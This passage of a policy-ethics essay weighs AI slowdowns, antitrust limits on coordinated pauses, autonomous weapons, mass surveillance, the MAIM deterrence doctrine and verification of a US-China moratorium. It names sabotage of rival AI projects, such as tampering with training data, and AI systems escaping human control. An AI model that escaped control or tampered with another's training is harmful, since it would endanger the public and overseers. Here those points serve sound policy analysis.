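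| **Dropping Anthropic's commitment to pause** | Right if its presence makes rivals much safer | Wrong if continuing imposes a grave risk | Permitted only if its lead would probably avert a catastrophe | Hard to justify before rivals have raced ahead |

### Slowing down together

Many people in the industry would prefer a slowdown that binds everyone. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Musk backed him.

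Amodei's November essay proposed legal requirements for the leading developers, including outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he still opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry uses regulation for its own benefit. The accusation is reasonable to raise, because established companies can often afford rules that would ruin a new competitor, but it doesn't show that the rules are unnecessary.

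Competitors who agree to slow down may also break the law. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Antitrust law exists to stop companies from agreeing to give customers less, and an agreement to release better models more slowly could look like an example.

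American courts have been unsympathetic to safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society said that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous structures, but the Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The AI companies have a different defence, which is that chief executives who publicly support the same idea haven't necessarily agreed to anything.

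Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The legal risk affects the moral argument because a company that will slow down only under an agreement with its competitors may have set a condition it can't lawfully meet. It can still slow down alone or ask the government to require every company to slow down.

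### Whether a conditional offer is enough

A company that says "we will slow if others do" can satisfy a duty to cooperate, as long as it is sincere, proposes terms that rivals could accept, and lets them check that it is complying. It is harder to say whether the company also satisfies the duty not to impose grave risks on the public.

The best case against the company is that it owes this duty to the people in danger, who have no control over its rivals. If two drivers are racing through a town, each may sincerely offer to slow down if the other does. A pedestrian who has to jump out of the way can fairly say that this offer has nothing to do with them, and that each driver should slow down now.

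Compensation wouldn't answer the complaint in the case of AI. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

The best case for the company is that stopping alone may protect nobody. Suppose two firms are pumping water from beneath a town, which is slowly sinking as a result, and if one stops, the other will pump twice as much. The residents gain nothing when one firm stops alone, so they need each firm to offer sincerely to stop together. If the other firm is also more careless, the residents might even ask the more careful one to continue.

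A company's risk can add to its rivals' risk, as a second racing car adds danger, or replace it, as a second pump may only change who takes the water. AI development has both features. If one company withdraws, others will take some of its customers and may build much the same systems. But each company's shortcuts can also make its models fail in their own way.

Amodei thinks the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how developers train their models, how closely they inspect them and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong, so he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. A company controls many of these factors whatever its competitors do.

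A conditional offer can therefore excuse a company only for failing to reduce danger that its rivals would create anyway. It doesn't excuse skipping tests, weakening security or releasing a model that has shown alarming behaviour, because those add risks of the company's own. Someone who accepts a strict side constraint against imposing grave risks will think even this limited excuse too generous, since a hired killer can't defend himself by offering to retire when the other killers do. The comparison is imperfect, because the killer intends each death, while the company only risks causing deaths.

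The offer also has to have a realistic chance of taking effect. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' precautions applies only if all of those with highly capable models have strong safety measures. If there are four such competitors and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of meeting the condition, the chance that all four do is

0.8⁴ = 0.41

or 41 per cent. One careless company is enough to release Anthropic from this commitment. A company could instead promise to slow down a little for each competitor that does the same, so that a single hold-out would weaken its restraint without ending it.

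## What governments may do to stay ahead

A government, unlike a company, can order every AI developer in its country to slow down and ask other governments to do the same. It also has a duty to protect its people, which may permit it to do some things that a company may not do.

The clearest difference is that citizens can authorise burdens on themselves. In the medical-records case, the laboratory simply takes the records. A legislature could instead publicly debate and pass a law that lets researchers use the records under strict security, compensates patients for leaks and allows objectors to opt out. Patients who opposed the law might still resent it, but they would have had a say and could campaign to repeal it. No such law could justify experimenting on the prisoners, because a majority can't consent to experiments on someone else's body. Voters also can't authorise harm to foreigners,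 who have no vote.

### Pfaff's three tests

C. Anthony Pfaff, a research professor at the US Army War College, set out a more detailed procedure in 2020 in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies*. It applies to technologies that change how armies compete, such as AI, cyberweapons and drugs that enhance soldiers. He thinks the duty to protect citizens can oblige a state to develop them, but he denies that states may risk harm or violate international norms "simply because adversaries do".

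Pfaff's first test concerns moral effects on autonomy (whether people still make moral choices and answer for them), justice, well-being and the social order. A weapon that is evil in itself fails immediately, even if a rival is building one. He makes a narrow exception for a state that, as a last resort, develops a forbidden weapon to get it banned or deter its use, and works on the ban at the same time. His precedent is Russia, which acquired exploding bullets in the 1860s, decided that they caused needless suffering, and called a conference in 1868 that banned them.

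The next test is necessity. Armies often call something necessary if it is the most efficient way to reach a goal, but Pfaff objects that this ignores the harm of breaking a norm. He would require a state to choose a less efficient option that breaks no norm, if that option is good enough to offset the rival's advantage. For example, an air force shouldn't give its pilots amphetamines if it could fly as many missions by training more crews. The technology must also prevent a disadvantage that an adversary could exploit, so a country with a secure lead would find it hard to argue that a bigger one is necessary.

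Finally, the harm must be proportionate to the good. For each foreseeable harm, however unlikely, Pfaff wants governments to ask whether the technology would still have been worth it if that harm occurred. Taken literally, this test is too strict. No technology would have been worth human extinction, so even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it would rule a technology out. The test works better as a way to make planners think about disasters they would rather ignore. Pfaff also requires controls that could limit harms nobody foresaw.

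During the Gulf War, the US military obtained permission to give soldiers a drug against nerve gas without their consent. It argued, in part, that it had had no time to test the drug's safety properly, but it had been stockpiling the drug since 1986 without collecting the data. The emergency was real, but the military lacked a properly tested drug because of its own neglect. Pfaff therefore wants governments to face the moral questions early in a technology's development.

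International law does little to make them do so. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, finds glaring gaps in how it regulates peacetime military preparations, even though designers build legal and moral judgements into a weapon's software long before anyone fires it.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

Autonomous weapons can react faster than people, keep soldiers out of danger and continue working when an enemy jams the link to their operators. If only a machine can react quickly enough to stop a rival's drones, a state that requires human approval for every shot may lose. This argument is strongest for defence against other machines. Warships already carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles.

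When such a weapon kills civilians, there may be nobody to blame. After an American air strike on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Afghanistan killed 42 people, the military punished those whose errors had caused it. But an autonomous weapon could hit a hospital even though its designers, commander and operator had all done their jobs properly. Pfaff considers holding commanders responsible anyway, but thinks this would be unfair and would discourage them from using the weapons. A state could at least accept liability without fault and compensate the victims, as the owner of a dangerous animal often must, although this wouldn't punish anyone.

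A more accurate weapon can kill more civilians if a government uses it more often. Suppose human crews hit the wrong target once in 100 strikes and autonomous weapons once in 200. A government that orders 1,000 strikes by human crews should expect 10 mistakes. If it orders 5,000 autonomous strikes because none of its own soldiers are at risk, it should expect 25.

Pfaff's necessity test would require a government to try less drastic options first, such as better protection against jamming, or weapons that find targets but wait for a person to approve the attack. Amodei has offered to help the Pentagon make autonomous weapons more reliable, which would reduce mistakes but would not solve the problem of who is to blame for them.

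Nuclear weapons are the most dangerous case. Rendall and colleagues worry that an AI race would push states towards automating launch decisions. Several governments have promised to keep humans involved, but the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automation, and a weaker state that was falling behind might be tempted to follow it. Enemies can also trick AI systems. Saving a few minutes in a crisis would not justify the risk that a machine starts a nuclear war by mistake.

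### Watching one's own citizens

Mass surveillance harms the people a state has a duty to protect, so a government that cites this duty to justify surveillance has to show that it makes them safer overall. The best argument for mass surveillance in an AI race is that it might catch spies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that current security can't prevent capable states from stealing AI models. People generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale. A government might therefore want to search everyone's messages for signs of espionage.

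Mass surveillance to find spies would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose there are 1,000 spies among 260 million adults, and an AI system flags 99 per cent of the spies and only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 990 spies and about 260,000 innocent people, so only one flagged person in 264 would be a spy. Better security at a few companies, background checks on staff who agree to them, and warrants against particular suspects would protect those companies' models more directly. Mass surveillance therefore seems to fail the necessity test.

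Mass surveillance also carries a political risk that accuracy rates don't measure, because a government that can read everyone's messages can find its critics as easily as it can find spies. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable.

A democracy can lose what it is defending by copying its rival, but this doesn't always happen. During the Second World War, Britain interned people without trial, issued identity cards and put off a general election. It remained a democracy, and voters removed Churchill when the election was held in July 1945. But the identity cards lasted until 1952, almost seven years after the war ended.

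A race in AI may have no clear end, as the Second World War did in 1945, so measures adopted to win it may never lapse. Governments can also use surveillance against people who want to abolish it. It therefore matters whether opponents of a measure could still organise, publish and vote to repeal it. They have some chance of doing so under an internment order that courts can review. They may have none under secret monitoring of every citizen, so the objection to such monitoring is much stronger.

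### Sabotaging a rival's project

Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the AI company Scale AI. They propose that states deter each other from seeking domination through AI by threatening to disable any project that attempts it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would have reason to attack both because it fears domination, as Katzke and Futerman describe, and because its rival might lose control of the AI.

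Their ladder of escalation has five levels:

1. spying on AI developers
2. secretly damaging a project, for instance by tampering with its training data
3. openly attacking data centres or power plants with cyberweapons
4. bombing them
5. threatening targets unrelated to AI, or wider hostilities

Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is so easy that the leading powers already deter each other with the threat of it. Burying a data centre would make it take three to five times as long to build and still wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal staff. To prevent a small attack from becoming a war, they want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections.

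Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) differs from the typical argument from advantage because a state that accepts it also gives up its own chance of domination. Under MAIM, Washington and Beijing may each disable the other's superintelligence project. A government that attacked its rival's project while continuing its own would only be using the attack to get ahead.

Even so, MAIM depends on a willingness to attack first. Just war theory distinguishes a pre-emptive attack on an enemy who is about to strike from a preventive attack on one who might strike someday. *Just war and imperial prerogative*, in Geo News, takes the usual view that pre-emptive attacks can be justified and preventive ones are aggression. Walzer allows a first strike when an enemy clearly intends to do harm, is actively preparing to, and would become much more dangerous with delay. Huntsman draws on these criteria in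 *Just Strike*, a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, and holds that imminence can make "all the moral difference".

Walzer argued about Iraq that the capacity to do harm isn't enough to justify an attack. Otherwise, any country could bomb a neighbour for growing too strong. Fear of domination is therefore a weak justification for sabotage unless the rival has threatened to use its system to dominate others.

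Fear that a rival will lose control of its technology is a better defence, because the danger doesn't depend on the rival's intentions. If my neighbour keeps unstable explosives against our shared wall and won't listen to warnings, I may be entitled to remove them even though my neighbour means me no harm. But I can hardly claim that right if I keep explosives there too. A state would have to stop its own dangerous project and seriously try to negotiate before it could use this defence.

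The lower levels of the ladder are easier to justify than bombing, but secret sabotage has an unusual danger. If it works and the rival doesn't notice, the rival may use a damaged model in hospitals or weapons. Tampering might even make the model harder to control. An open attack on a cooling system is safer in that respect, because everyone knows that something has broken.

According to UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026), drones struck three Amazon data centres in the Gulf on 1 March, the first documented case of armed forces deliberately targeting commercial data centres. The Intercept (2026) quoted the legal expert Ioannis Kalpouzos as saying that a data centre is a lawful target if its use is solely or primarily military. But the countries involved were already in an armed conflict, as Just Security noted in its analysis. A strike between countries at peace would start an armed conflict,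 and the data centre might also be serving ordinary customers.

Some invented numbers show how much a bombing would have to achieve. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of starting a war that kills ten million people, which is 500,000 deaths on average. The rival's project has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The attacker is 80 per cent sure of having found the right building, and there is a 25 per cent chance that the delay would give people enough time to prevent the catastrophe. The probability that the bombing prevents one is

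0.05 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.01

so on the expected-outcome test, the catastrophe would have to kill more than 50 million people. Human extinction easily meets that condition. But a threshold deontologist who requires the act to have a good chance of working would forbid the bombing. Even if the catastrophe were certainly coming, the bombing would prevent it only 20 per cent of the time.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that delay may achieve little. Sabotage could slow AI down for a while but probably not stop it permanently, because chips and algorithms would keep improving. If companies learned to resist cyberattacks, states could stop them only with missiles. MAIM also requires leaders on each side to believe that the others would really attack, and one leader who didn't believe it could start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether states should adopt MAIM.

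A government might keep the ability to sabotage a rival and hope never to use it. Pfaff accepts similar reasoning about nuclear weapons. He thinks a state may sometimes possess them for deterrence even if it could almost never rightly use them. But a threat deters only if the rival believes it, and the easiest way to make it believable is to be willing to carry it out.

### Stop, bargain or keep going

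A government that leads in AI can stop alone, offer to stop if its rival does, or continue racing with safeguards.

| | What it needs from the rival | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| **Unilateral restraint** | Nothing | The rival overtakes it |
| **Conditional restraint** | A promise it can check | The rival cheats, or talks go on while both sides race |
| **Racing with safeguards** | Nothing | The safeguards fail, or the rival attacks out of fear |

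The Trump administration has mostly chosen to race. Rendall and colleagues quote the president's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Mills (2026) reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that after a September summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail. Prosecutors usually act after someone has done harm, so they are little protection against an irreversible disaster. In November, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. This would permit any precaution the American lead is large enough to allow, but it gives no reason to stop if a system proves too dangerous to build.

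*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) proposes safeguards for a country's rivals, whereas safeguards usually protect people from a country's own AI. The United States would keep its lead but commit itself never to "trample" other nations, meaning to use AI to threaten their survival. This commitment is meant to give frightened rivals less reason to start a preventive war.

An American promise not to trample China could prevent a war without being completely convincing. Suppose China thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that AI can bring a decisive strategic advantage, an 80 per cent chance that the United States would get it, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then trample China. Multiplied together, these put China's chance of being trampled at about 34 per cent. If China would go to war at anything above 30 per cent, the promise would only have to lower the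 last figure to 50 per cent, which would bring the total down to 28. If China were certain that AI would bring a decisive advantage and that the United States would get it, the promise would have to lower the last figure below 30 per cent.

Patell and Guest admit that even this may be difficult. A president who breaks a promise today loses trust, but a country that could dominate the world might no longer need anyone's trust. The next president may also have different aims. Patell and Guest therefore look at measures that would make trampling difficult or impossible, such as hardware that prevents a system from having certain abilities.

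The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is closer to unilateral restraint. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published by Reason in November, reported that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. It has not become law. An American statute can't bind Chinese developers, so how much passing it would disadvantage the United States depends heavily on what China is trying to build.

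Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin called the belief that China wouldn't slow down if America did "complete BS". But in December, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Gao wanted rules to make AI trustworthy, not to hold it back.

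Chan and Gao could both be right. A country that wants AI in its factories and hospitals has good reason to reject a general slowdown, but if it isn't trying to build superintelligence, it would lose little by agreeing not to build it. An American offer limited to superintelligence would therefore have a better chance of being accepted than a request to slow down AI as a whole. Xi has said that AI should remain under human control, which is at least consistent with such an offer.

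The tone of the offer matters too. When American executives called for a slowdown in September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson answered that fear-mongering and confrontation would disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly argues that Washington's efforts to hold back Chinese companies could provoke a conflict and prevent cooperation on safety. A supporter of chip controls can reply that China would have less reason to bargain if it could buy the chips it needs to catch up. That may be true, but China also has less reason to bargain if the controls will stay in place whatever it agrees to.

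The September summit between the US and China produced plans for a channel to handle AI incidents and a dialogue in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the negotiators to discuss loss of control despite their lack of trust. This seems sensible, because each side wants the other to keep control of its systems even if they agree on nothing else. But neither side has given up any capability so far.

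Countries left out of these talks would still bear much of the risk. On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Independent overseers would help because each competitor otherwise judges its own conduct. But a framework would make it safer for Washington or Beijing to stop only if the other joined.

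### What inspectors would have to show

Hendrycks and colleagues call a moratorium without verification "toothless", but how much verification a government needs depends on why it is stopping development. It needs none if it expects its own next system to escape control, but if it mainly fears domination by a rival, it needs to know that it would discover cheating in time to respond.

Governments can estimate fairly precisely how much warning they need. Suppose inspectors visit every three months, the governments take another month to agree that a violation has occurred, and the country that stopped needs four months to restart its own programme. The total is eight months, so verification has to show that no secret project could reach a dangerous system in less time.

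Verifying such an agreement would mostly mean counting chips. Suppose a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips six months to train, which is 600,000 chip-months. A side that hid 10,000 chips would need 60 months, far more than eight. But if better algorithms halve the computing power required each year, the same chips could train the system in 30 months after one year, 15 after two and 7.5 after three. An agreement that was safe when both sides signed it would fail in its third year unless inspectors had found more of the chips or learned to respond faster.

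Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing, ideally without learning any secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could examine the code on site and report only whether the facility is obeying the rules. This might work eventually, but both governments would first have to trust the inspecting system. Neither would accept one that the other had built alone, so they would probably have to develop it together. Inspectors would also need a list of existing models, because a state that had secretly finished a stronger one before the agreement would begin with an advantage.

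Demanding certainty would be a mistake, since racing is dangerous too. Suppose a government thinks that continuing carries a 5 per cent chance of extinction and a 20 per cent chance of losing to a rival that would dominate it, and considers domination half as bad as extinction. Counting extinction as 1, the expected harm of continuing is

(0.05 × 1) + (0.20 × 0.5) = 0.15

If a government stops, the main danger is that its rival cheats and wins. Stopping is better as long as the chance of that is below 30 per cent, or slightly less if the rival's system might also escape control. The limit falls to 25 per cent for a government that considers domination as bad as extinction, but even that government does not need proof that its rival will comply.

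Either government could start building this capacity without giving anything up. It could register its large stocks of chips, pay for research on inspection, and let foreign experts test the methods at a data centre that holds no secrets. A government that has spent almost nothing on verification, and then says it can't stop because nobody can verify an agreement, is in the same position as the military that had no time to test a drug it had owned for years.
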